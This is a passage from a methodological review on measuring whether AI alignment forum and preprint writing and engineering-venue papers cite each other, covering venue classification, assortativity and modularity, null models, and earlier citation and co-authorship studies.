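Once the Ji survey has a single entry, it must still be assigned to a side. It belongs to the forum and preprint literature by first venue, but to the engineering literature by final venue. Of its 225 references, about 56 are to forum posts or papers labelled arXiv, and at least 12 are to IEEE or ACM papers. About 25 per cent of its references therefore cross to the other side if the survey counts as engineering work, compared with about 5 per cent if it counts as a preprint.

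Classifying papers by first venue shows where they came from, but so many engineers now post preprints that it would remove much of the engineering side's best-known work. Classifying by final venue removes papers from the forum and preprint side once they are published elsewhere. Final venue still seems the better choice for studying whether the two groups read each other's work, because it identifies the referees and readers the authors were eventually writing for.

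Classifying papers by their eventual venue misdescribes early citations. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's paper on side effects was on arXiv for a year before the AIES conference published it in 2020. Someone who cited it in 2019 was citing a preprint and could not have known that it would become an engineering paper. An analyst with dates for every version can classify such citations by the paper's status when it was cited and check whether the result changes much.

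A conference can also change publisher. ACM published the AIES proceedings in 2020, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the conference's other sponsor, has published them since 2024. If papers are sorted strictly by publisher, two similar AIES papers from different years can fall into different groups. Assigning the whole conference to one group, and stating that choice, would be simpler.

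Machine-learning conferences should stay in a separate group here too. With only two groups, the debate paper by Khan and colleagues, which was published at ICML, could be classed as a preprint because it is on arXiv or as engineering work because it was peer reviewed.

### Fairness and computer vision

The analyst also has to decide which engineering papers are about alignment. Silva and Oduro, who title one section "Definitions are a Design Choice", define safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put discrimination under ethics. They count 2,182 safety papers under this definition, of which only 63 appeared at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO (an ACM conference on equity and access). If fairness and the rest of AI ethics also counted, those three conferences would contribute about 1,500 papers.

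Fairness papers could count as alignment papers, since a hiring system that rejects qualified women is not doing what its owners intended, or at least what they say they intended. But fairness research has its own founding papers and its own disputes with AI safety, so a citation study that included all of it would largely measure how separate safety and ethics research are. A narrower rule would include a FAccT paper if it studies how to make a system follow somebody's intentions or values, for example whose preferences a language model learns, and exclude a paper that only measures unequal error rates. Because people will draw this line differently, the study should also report its result with all the fairness papers included.

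Computer vision could distort the result even more, because the big vision conferences, several of which IEEE sponsors, publish thousands of papers a year. Papers on matching up images are easy to exclude, but papers on robustness are harder to classify. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count work on classifiers that withstand noise or doctored images as AI safety. So do Roytburg and Miller, who sort papers partly by keywords in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), whereas Silva and Oduro put the robustness of narrow systems in a separate class. If all this work counts as alignment, vision papers that mostly cite other vision papers could dominate the engineering side and make it look far more insular than the people at CHI or ICRA are. It seems better to leave out general robustness papers unless they deal with a system's goals or human oversight of it.

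Any rule for choosing papers has to apply to forum posts as well. Kirchner and colleagues accepted nearly every Alignment Forum post as alignment research because of where it appeared, while an arXiv paper had to be about alignment. For a fair comparison, the people or models doing the sorting should be given the text without the venue's name. Many posts have no abstract, so when Kirchner and colleagues clustered the texts, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

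## How to measure separation between two literatures

Once each work has been assigned to one of the two literatures, an analyst can count the citations within each literature and from each to the other, then compare these four counts with those expected by chance. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Links from | To engineering | To forum and preprint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
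| Engineering | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Forum and preprint | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,900 | 4,000 |

This example omits machine-learning conferences to keep the sums short. A real study would give them their own row and column, and the formulas would still work.

### Shares and expected links

The simplest measure is the cross-citation share:

cross-citation share = links to the other side ÷ all links that the side makes

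This is 100 / 1,000, or 10 per cent, for the engineering papers and 200 / 3,000, or 6.7 per cent, for the forum and preprint works, so the forum and preprint authors look slightly more insular.

But a bigger literature attracts more links whatever anyone's reading habits are. Of the 4,000 links, 2,900 (72.5 per cent) go to forum and preprint works, so engineers who paid no attention to the divide would send about 725 of their 1,000 links there. In general:

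expected links from i to j = links made by i × links received by j ÷ all links

In the other direction, the expected number is 3,000 × 1,100 / 4,000, or 825. The ratio of observed to expected links is 100 / 725 = 0.14 for the engineers and 200 / 825 = 0.24 for the forum authors. Both are far below 1, the ratio at which a side cites the other as often as chance predicts. The order has also reversed. The engineers now look more insular because they had much more of the other side's work to cite.

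Some studies report the ratio of observed to expected citations as a percentage. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether computer scientists under-cite papers by women, using (observed − expected) / expected, which is the ratio minus one. On that scale, the engineers under-cite the forum authors by 86 per cent, and the forum authors under-cite the engineers by 76 per cent.

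### Assortativity and modularity

The assortativity coefficient, r, combines both directions in one number. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* defines it using the fraction of all links that run from group i to group j (eᵢⱼ), the fraction that group i makes (aᵢ), and the fraction that group i receives (bᵢ).

r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σaᵢbᵢ)

The fraction of links that stay inside a group, Σeᵢᵢ, is (900 + 2,800) / 4,000 = 0.925. The fraction that would stay inside by chance, Σaᵢbᵢ, is 0.25 × 0.275 + 0.75 × 0.725 = 0.6125. So r = (0.925 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125), or about 0.81.

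The top half of the formula has its own name, modularity:

Q = Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢ

*Community structure in directed networks* (Leicht and Newman, 2007) describes modularity, Q, as the fraction of links within groups minus the expected fraction. In the example, Q is 0.31, and its maximum, 1 − Σaᵢbᵢ, is only 0.39. Dividing Q by that maximum gives r.

Analysts mostly use modularity to find groups, using software to search for the division of a network that gives the highest Q. Leicht and Newman ran such a search on 1,225 American political blogs without using data on their politics. It found two communities, one with 97 per cent of the conservative blogs and the other with 93 per cent of the liberal ones. The same search on alignment works would be a useful check on the labels. If it found communities such as robotics and interpretability, each with a mixture of venues, the divide between engineering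 venues and forums would not be the main one in the field.

An r of 1 means that no links cross. An r of 0 means that both sides divide their links in the same proportions, though they may still cite each other at different rates. Suppose engineering papers sent 800 of their 1,000 links to forum and preprint works, and forum and preprint works sent 2,400 of their 3,000 links to their own side. Both groups would then send 80 per cent of their links to forum and preprint works, so r would be 0, even though 80 per cent of the engineering links would cross and only 20 per cent of the others would.

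Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, raise this problem and a second one about group size. They generated networks in which the tendency to link within one's own group stayed at 0.8 and only the size of the smaller group changed. As that group shrank, r fell from 0.6 towards 0. Their correction divides each eᵢⱼ by the two groups' shares of the works (not of the links) before calculating r. An alignment study may well need this correction, since one side could easily have ten times as many works as the other.

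The same average r can also hide very different local patterns. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte, 2017) shows five networks of 40 points and 160 links, all with an r of 0. In one, the groups mix evenly throughout. In the others, points link mainly within their own group in some parts of the network and mainly across groups in other parts. An analyst should therefore also calculate r separately for robotics, human-computer interaction and security, where citation habits may be quite different.

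### What 300 missing references do

Suppose someone checks the invented example against the printed bibliographies and finds that the index omitted 300 references from engineering papers to forum posts. The crossing links then rise from 100 to 400, and the engineering total rises to 1,300.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cross-citation share | 10% | 31% |
| Engineering observed-to-expected ratio | 0.14 | 0.41 |
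| Forum and preprint cross-citation share | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Forum and preprint observed-to-expected ratio | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| r | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The engineers' share has tripled, and they now cite the other literature far more readily than the forum authors do. The forum authors' ratio has changed slightly, even though none of their links changed, because the expected numbers depend on the whole table.

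The usual margin of error doesn't include the error from missing references. Newman estimates it with the jackknife, which recalculates r with each link left out in turn and adds up the squared changes. For the original table this gives a standard error of about 0.01, whereas the missing references moved r by 0.15. The jackknife measures the effect of chance on the links in the index, so it can't account for links missing from the index.

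It also treats every link as an independent measurement, but references in the same paper aren't independent. The survey by Ji and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* would supply about 56 crossing links on its own if it counted as engineering work. Leaving out or resampling whole papers at a time would be better.

### Shared references

Two literatures can draw on the same sources without citing each other. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, grouped papers by the references that they had in common. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) gives a common formula for the strength of this coupling:

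coupling = shared references ÷ √(references in A × references in B)

If a CHI paper with 40 references and a forum post with 10 have 4 in common, their coupling is 4 / √(40 × 10), or 0.2. Coupling ranges from 0 for no shared references to 1 for identical lists. It can be calculated the day a work appears, before anyone has cited it, which helps in a field where so much of the work is recent.

Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, defined co-citation as the number of times that later works cite two documents together. This number can grow for years after both documents appear, whereas bibliographic coupling, the number of references two papers share, stays fixed. If many NeurIPS papers cite a particular forum post alongside a particular ICRA paper, the two are probably relevant to each other. But this is evidence about what NeurIPS authors have read, and the post's author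 and the roboticists may never have heard of each other.

Bibliographic coupling is probably a more useful addition to a count of direct citations than co-citation is. Small found that co-citation patterns in particle physics generally agreed with direct citation patterns but differed significantly from coupling patterns, so co-citation may add little to the direct count.

Small overlaps are hard to interpret. According to *Generating Local Maps of Science using Deep Bibliographic Coupling* (2021), two papers picked at random almost never share a reference, and even two or three shared references out of 20 mean little. Papers on language models also tend to cite the same few famous works, even when their authors otherwise read different work.

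*Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) deals with this by shuffling the references among documents many times. Each document keeps the same number of references and each reference is cited as often as before, so sharing a classic that half the field cites counts for little. Two documents count as close only if few of the shuffles bring them as close as they really are. The paper then does the same with the documents' words, which sorts pairs of documents into four kinds, depending on whether they are close in references, words, both or neither. The relevant pairs here are those with the same topic but different references. If pairs of a CHI paper and a forum post on the same problem usually fell into this category, while pairs of CHI papers on the same problem usually didn't, this would be good evidence that the two groups read different work.

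### Null models

The expected numbers in the worked example come from a simple null model, which keeps the number of links each side makes and receives but otherwise assigns links at random. A better model keeps those numbers for each work, so a survey with 225 references still has 225 and a heavily cited preprint receives as many citations as before.

*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes an easy way to randomize a citation network. The software picks two citation links at random and swaps the works they point to. It skips any swap that would create a duplicate link or make a paper cite something from a later year. After about 50 swaps for every link in the network, the links reflect little of what the authors actually chose to cite.

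The rule that no work can cite a later one is essential. Ren, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *Randomizing growing networks with a time-respecting null model*, randomised the citations among a large set of physics papers without such a rule, and 32 per cent of the resulting links pointed forward in time. In alignment, this would count engineering papers as failing to cite posts that had not yet been written. Ren and colleagues go further than the year rule by dividing the network's history into short periods and shuffling links only within each period, so every work also receives its citations at about the same time as in the real network. The periods can't be too short, because with a single link in each there is nothing to shuffle and the random network is identical to the real one.

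The publication year may be too late a cutoff for what a conference paper could have cited. A paper published in May might have been submitted the previous autumn, so it could hardly have cited a post from March. The submission date is a better cutoff where the venue publishes it.

The analyst repeats the shuffling many times, counts the crossing links in each random network, and uses the average as the expected number. Nakajima and colleagues made 100 such networks and treated the observed count as significantly different if it was more than 3.09 standard deviations from the average, which corresponds to a probability below 0.001. With thousands of links, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the ratio matters more than the p-value.

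A quicker method keeps the links fixed and shuffles the labels. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used this on a co-authorship network, along with a shuffle of the links. With citations, this test finds a divide too easily, because works cite others on their own subject and almost any label correlated with subject will pass. Shuffling labels only among works on the same subject from the same year would make the test fair.

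A randomized network can also hold too much fixed. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) swaps links only if they agree on the year and venue of both the citing and the cited paper. That is reasonable for following changes in citation patterns over time, but it would be useless here. Because the venue determines which side a paper is on, every random network would have exactly as many crossing links as the real one, and the ratio would be 1 however divided the field was.

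### Matching by subject

Holding subject fixed probably makes the biggest difference to a null model, because authors who work on different problems have little reason to cite each other.

In the invented example, suppose that 800 of the engineers' original 1,000 links lead to works on robot control, where only 5 per cent of the works available to cite are on the forum and preprint side. The other 200 lead to works on learning from human feedback, where the figure is 50 per cent. The number of crossing links expected by chance is now 40 + 100 = 140 instead of 725. The engineers made 100, so their ratio is 0.71 instead of 0.14. Most of the apparent separation came from the engineers' focus on robot control.

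Nakajima and colleagues replaced each cited paper in a real dataset with a random one on the same topic, from the same country and from a venue of the same rank. Papers with women as both first and last authors received 10.1 per cent fewer citations than unmatched random draws predict, but only 6.3 per cent fewer than the matched draws predict. An alignment study could use this method but should not match on venue rank, because forum posts don't have one and matching on it would keep each random replacement in the same literature as the original.

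Subject labels that don't come from citations are hard to find. According to *Topics*, a help page for OpenAlex, the index's 4,516 topics began as clusters of works that cite each other. Until October 2026, the software that assigned works to topics also used citations and the journal. If engineers and forum authors who study the same problem never cite each other, such a system may put their work under different topics, and matching by topic will then hide their separation. (Nakajima and colleagues used OpenAlex topics from 2024, so this may have slightly shrunk the gap they measured.) The current software uses the title, the abstract and the name of the source. This is much better, but the source's name can still indicate which literature a work belongs to.

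Language models that turn a paper into a list of numbers can have the same fault. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) trained one, *SPECTER*, to place papers close together if one cites the other and further apart if not. It needs only a title and abstract to process a new paper, but it learned similarity from citations.

The two literatures may use different words for the same thing. Forum writers call an AI system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down, while a roboticist may describe much the same property as accepting human intervention. Software that compares vocabulary could file their work under different subjects and miss a case where each should have cited the other. The safest method is probably to list specific problems in neutral language and assign each work to one of them.

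Even good matching can hide separation that arises because the two literatures cover different topics. If engineers never cite work on deceptive AI systems because only forum authors write about them, a matched comparison will not count that as a gap. The study should therefore report the unmatched ratio too.

### Direction and purpose

Leicht and Newman built an artificial network to show how much an analyst can miss by ignoring the direction of links. The network had 32 points in two groups. Any two points were equally likely to be linked, but the links between the groups mostly ran in one direction. The standard method, which ignored direction, found no real groups. Their directed version put all but one of the points in the right group.

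In the corrected example above, 31 per cent of the engineers' links cross but only 6.7 per cent of the forum authors' do, and an r of 0.65 does not show either rate. A difference like this would mean that ideas travel from the forums into engineering papers much more than they travel back, which would need a different remedy from mutual neglect.

A citation between the two literatures may also be weak evidence of influence. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* calls some citations rhetorical, meaning that authors add them to persuade readers or because a referee insisted, not because the work influenced them. This could affect the two directions differently, since CHI papers are refereed and forum posts usually aren't.

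Critical citations are a smaller problem than the cursory mentions that fill introductions. *Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals* reports that the available studies mostly find critical citations relatively infrequent. Someone who attacks a paper's methods has also presumably read it, so for a study of who reads whom, a hostile citation is better evidence of contact than a polite one in a long list.

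Researchers have sorted citations by purpose for decades. Chubin and Moitra proposed six categories in 1975, reprinted in *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), that range from references the findings depend on, through "perfunctory" ones mentioned without comment, to ones the citing author calls completely wrong. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) uses a language model to label each citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Its "contrasting" category includes both real disagreement and baselines that the new paper improves on, which is fine for this purpose because both involve engagement with the cited work. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) also distinguishes citing a work for its method or idea from citing it only to show that studies on a subject exist, a distinction that would be very useful here.

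Authors often cite work from their own side only in passing, so a measure of separation should compare the rate of passing mentions in citations between the two literatures with the rate in citations within each. If 70 per cent of citations between the literatures are passing mentions but so are 65 per cent of those within a literature, the two kinds of citation differ little.

### A direct test

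A study that put all this together would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose the venues, the years and the rules for what counts as alignment, and publish them before counting any links. Collect everything the chosen venues published, merge the versions of each work, and keep machine-learning conferences as a third group.
2. Take the references from the bibliographies of papers and the hyperlinks in posts. Check a random sample from each side by hand, perhaps 200 works, to estimate how many crossing references the software missed in each direction.
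3. Assign each work to a specific problem with its venue hidden. Set aside the problems on which one side has published almost nothing.
4. Remove self-citations, including those where the two works share only one author, and count the remaining links in each direction.
5. Shuffle the links about 1,000 times, keeping each work's number of links, its date and its subject. Calculate the observed-to-expected ratio for each direction, with a margin of error from resampling whole works.
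6. Measure the coupling between works on the same problem, both across the divide and within each side.
7. Read a few hundred crossing links, and as many that stay within a side, and record what the author used each one for.
8. Repeat the count for two engineering venues, such as CHI and ICRA.

Step 8 is needed because specialists everywhere neglect work in neighbouring fields. If CHI papers cite ICRA papers on the same problem as rarely as they cite the forums, the field is split into many small communities, and the gap with the forums is just one example.

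Separation would be the best explanation if both ratios were low within the same subject, lower than the ratio between CHI and ICRA, and still low after correction for missing references. Weak coupling would be further evidence of separation. No standard cut-off defines a low ratio, but half the expected number would be a reasonable one to announce in advance.

Ratios near 1 within each subject would be evidence against separation. So would a gap in the raw counts that disappeared after matching, because it would mean the two groups of researchers were working on different problems rather than ignoring each other's answers. If direct links were rare but coupling was strong, the most likely reason would be that both groups read the same machine-learning papers. Each group would still miss work published only by the other.

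## What the existing network studies found

Nobody has published a study that counts citations in both directions between engineering venues and the forum and preprint literature. The closest studies count citations in only one direction, or use software to group papers by citation regardless of where they appeared. Others use co-authorship, or compare safety research with AI ethics, which is a different divide. One team describes a deep split and another a well-connected field, results that look contradictory at first.

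### Citation evidence

Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, came closest to a direct test. They suspected that software engineering researchers rarely consider long-term AI safety, meaning the safety of systems that match or exceed human abilities. They searched the references of several AI safety surveys for works that more than one survey cited, and chose 44 works as foundational. They then used Semantic Scholar to find every paper from 2012 to March 2023 that cited at least one of the 44. Hardly any of the 6,565 papers they found came from software engineering. The shares in this table are calculated from their counts.

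| Venues | Papers citing a foundational work | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, KDD) | 225 | 24,731 | 0.91% |
| General AI (AAAI, IJCAI) | 87 | 17,906 | 0.49% |
| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 40 | 15,561 | 0.26% |
| Computer vision (CVPR, ECCV, ICCV) | 17 | 21,192 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering journals | 5 | 6,082 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering conferences (ICSE, FSE, ASE, ISSTA) | 4 | 7,744 | 0.05% |
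| Programming languages (PLDI, POPL, ICFP, OOPSLA) | 0 | 1,550 | 0% |

One of the four conference papers was really a journal article, which the database had filed under a conference of the same name.

Papers at the machine-learning conferences were about 18 times as likely to cite one of the 44 foundational works as papers at the software engineering conferences. But software engineers aren't unusual among specialists, since computer vision researchers, whose whole field is AI, cited these works almost as rarely. None of the 1,550 programming languages papers cited any of them, but this is little evidence that the field cites them less than software engineering does, because fewer than one citing paper would be expected at the software engineers' rate.

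Most software engineering papers also had no particular reason to cite work on AI. Gros and colleagues estimate that 33 per cent of the papers at the four conferences in 2022 mentioned AI in the title or abstract, up from 4 per cent in 2012. If a fifth of the 7,744 papers were about AI, the four citing papers would make up 0.26 per cent of the AI papers, the same share as in language processing.

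The rows of the table match the engineering venues only loosely. KDD, in the machine-learning row, is an ACM conference. IEEE sponsors CVPR and ICCV, and some of the software engineering journals belong to commercial publishers. The 44 works are also not all forum and preprint literature. The oldest is a 1960 *Science* article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The count would miss a paper that cited a LessWrong post but none of the 44. It also includes only citations to the 44 works, so it can't show whether alignment researchers cite software engineers.

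Gros and colleagues conclude that there is "likely limited sharing of ideas" between the two communities. They point out that plenty of research on robustness or interpretability is motivated by safety but cites none of the classic safety papers. The few software engineering papers that did cite one mostly dealt with the robustness of machine-learning systems. The study's figures support the conclusion of limited sharing, but not the stronger claim that software engineers neglect safety research more than, say, vision researchers do.

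For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used the Map of Science, a resource from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, in which software sorts papers into clusters according to the citations between them. They used a keyword search to find 42 clusters that were mostly about AI and in which at least 5 per cent of papers used a safety term. After reading samples of titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, which contained 15,197 papers in total. Three clusters covered robustness, two interpretability, and three reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its goal should be.

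Reward learning is the most relevant topic here because both roboticists and alignment researchers work on it. All three reward-learning clusters, with 4,039 papers, lay within research on human-robot interaction, and their most cited work was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 arXiv preprint that turned general worries about AI into a technical research agenda, belonged instead to a cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI. The other most cited works in that cluster were all books, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

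Papers on teaching goals to robots had closer citation ties to each other than to "Concrete Problems", the safety researchers' best-known agenda. This is probably the best published evidence that the two literatures are separate, but it is indirect. The software puts each paper only in the cluster where its ties are strongest, so robotics papers could have cited "Concrete Problems" hundreds of times and still been placed in their own cluster. The database behind the map includes arXiv but not the forums, so any citations to forum posts are missing.

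The two groups may also have had different aims. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward-learning work aimed to make robots more responsive to their users and had little to do with the danger of giving a system the wrong goal. They found it hard to decide which papers were relevant. In their main text they estimate that 81 per cent of the papers in one of the three clusters were relevant, but in an appendix they give 56 per cent for the same cluster.

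### Co-authorship

In the most detailed network study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed.

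About 23 per cent of these papers came from FAccT, AIES and SaTML, and the rest from conferences on machine learning, language processing and general AI. None came from arXiv or the forums. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they are not peer reviewed and many reappear as conference papers. Finding the relevant preprints would also have meant following the network connections they wanted to measure. These are good reasons, but the study therefore provides no direct evidence about the forum and preprint literature.

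They chose co-authorship over citations because a joint paper requires full engagement with a colleague's research, whereas citations are noisy and run in one direction. But that direction is an advantage for studying who reads whom.

They found an overall homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that about five in six links between co-authors joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for links involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the two groups counts against each group's figure but only once in the total. For every such link there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 links stayed within a group. The assortativity coefficient works out at about 0.66.

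That is a lot of separation, but some of it comes from the method. Two authors are linked if they wrote a paper together, and the same paper helps determine how each of them is labelled. Suppose five people who don't care about the distinction write a paper on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. The paper pushes all five towards the safety label, so the ten links between them are likely to count as links within safety. If each of the five has written only one other paper, this one is half the evidence used to label them.

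Roytburg and Miller tested for significance by shuffling the labels among authors, but this can't correct for the problem, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on who wrote what together. Some of the 83.1 per cent would therefore appear even if authors chose co-authors without regard to side. Under the stated definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be linked, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. About 17 per cent of the links do cross, so the calculation must have used a looser rule for assigning authors to sides. A fairer calculation would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

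Authors also worked across the two subjects more than the headline finding suggests. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 2,328 (51 per cent) were mixed, 1,233 were pure safety and 1,003 were pure ethics. However, a single term from the other list was enough to classify an author as mixed. The lists also overlap in meaning, with "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list.

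Roytburg and Miller also studied the people who connect the two sides. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, as in most sciences.

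The paper describes the connection between safety and ethics as extremely fragile. The top 1 per cent of authors initially accounted for 58.0 per cent of the chains, but for none after the 100 best-connected authors were removed. The figure also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network, so this kind of fragility isn't peculiar to safety and ethics.

A further test measured how many pairs of authors could be connected by a chain of a given length.

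| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that only 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs (one safety author and one ethics author) were within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be connected than mixed pairs. Ethics authors seem to be loosely connected to everyone, including each other. At seven steps, mixed pairs were no longer significantly below the average for pairs on the same side. The clearest sign of a divide is at three steps, where mixed pairs were the least likely to be connected.

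There is probably a divide between safety and ethics, but a milder one than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe it as social and institutional, and "not necessarily a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination". The published version of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* links to their code and filtered data, so somebody could look up the references of the same 6,442 papers to see whether people who don't write together still cite each other.

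A smaller 2026 co-authorship study gives nearly the opposite impression. A team of doctoral students in social science hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They sorted the institutions by type, such as universities and companies, and measured how much institutions tended to collaborate with their own type. The assortativity coefficient was 0.087, close to no preference. They compared AI safety to a trading zone, where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

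The team considered using citations but decided against it for three reasons. They couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought a citation was more ambiguous than a joint paper, since an author may cite work to attack it. And they were more interested in collaboration than in influence. The age problem affects rankings of papers by citations received, but it matters much less for a count of links between two groups, where the analyst can compare works of the same age.

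The choice of papers limits what this network can show. To find the works that practitioners regard as the canon, the students began with landmark papers, followed up leads from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and social media, and checked the result against expert reading lists. An ICRA paper that nobody in the safety community had noticed was very unlikely to be included, so the network could look well connected no matter how isolated the roboticists were.

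### Signs of contact in the text

Besides references and author lists, a paper's text can also be evidence of contact, if it discusses the other side's arguments. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers from the safety field with 1,775 from the ethics field. The ethics set was everything that AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. The safety set included peer-reviewed work as well as preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

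This dataset matches the divide between engineering venues and forums more closely than Roytburg and Miller's does, because ACM published most of the first set and part of the second is forum and preprint literature. However, it still contains no forum posts, and the ethics papers are only a small part of what engineering venues publish.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the full text of each paper separately on how directly the paper engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. These scores placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category called disengagement. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

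The 95.4 per cent is the share of papers scored as disengaged, not a citation rate. Some of those papers may well cite the other field, since a passing citation gets 2 out of 4 for engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a score based on the text can't establish that anyone refused. A FAccT paper about loan decisions and a preprint about how a language model works internally may not discuss each other simply because neither is relevant to the other. It would help to know how often safety papers discuss the positions of other branches of safety. If that figure were also around 5 per cent, the 95.4 per cent would be weak evidence of a divide specific to ethics.

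Comparing texts can also show whether two sets of works cover similar topics. When Kirchner and colleagues plotted the Forum posts and arXiv papers they had clustered, each source tended to occupy its own region, with a gradual transition between the two. This gives some support for treating posts and preprints as a single literature. The plot provides no evidence about the engineering venues, because they were not shown as a separate group.

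### Counts of safety papers

Counts of papers show where safety research appears and whether its authors come from the established safety community, but they don't include links such as citations. Silva and Oduro found that the share of papers on safety at ten AI conferences rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers came from the three conferences on ethics and society, and the rest came from conferences on machine learning, general AI or language processing.

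Safety papers made up 3.7 per cent of the output of the ethics conferences, which are mostly ACM's, and 3.1 per cent of the output of the other seven conferences. A paper at an ethics conference was therefore slightly more likely to be about safety. The ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, but the other seven published 97.5 per cent of all the papers in the study, so the low count is not strong evidence that safety researchers stay away from the ethics conferences.

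Another 2026 project used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The share of accepted papers about safety grew from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. The 2025 figure was 6.1 per cent, close to Silva and Oduro's, although the two teams used different models and definitions.

The same team searched the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could get, about 150 named at least one, either in an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2019, five out of nine did. The search will have missed some connections, but most of the growth evidently comes from people outside the established safety organisations.

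These newcomers could greatly affect who cites whom. A researcher who comes to safety from an ordinary computer science department may already know the robotics or security literature and may never have read the Alignment Forum. If so, safety papers at machine-learning conferences might now cite engineering venues more than they used to and the forums less, but nobody has checked their references.

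The broadest counts come from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses a trained model to pick out safety articles from a very large database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000 English-language articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Each total is about 2 per cent of all AI research in its period. ETO's latest tables, *AI safety*, list 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

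Not all of this increase is real growth. The American share fell from 40 per cent to 30 and then 21 over three periods that overlap by five years each, which is too fast to be a real change in who does the research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields, which probably explain much of the change.

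ETO's definition is meant to cover anything commonly linked to AI safety, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the car parts manufacturer Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, ahead of Nvidia, with 83. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, but both publish much of their safety research on their own websites, so a count of formal articles is a poor measure of how much they do. In ETO's 2018 to 2023 data, safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, but the figures don't show who cited them.

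An older count is weighted even more towards engineering. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published between 1985 and 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of the Scopus results were relevant. The journals with the most articles on technical safety were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200). The keyword "fuzzy systems" appeared 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times, and neither is a common topic on the Alignment Forum.

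Juric and colleagues noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only as preprints, or in blogs and the comments beneath them, and warned that this makes ideas harder to share and "reinventing more likely". This was their judgement of the field. They counted publications but did not examine references, so they did not measure how much sharing took place.

### Why the results seem to disagree

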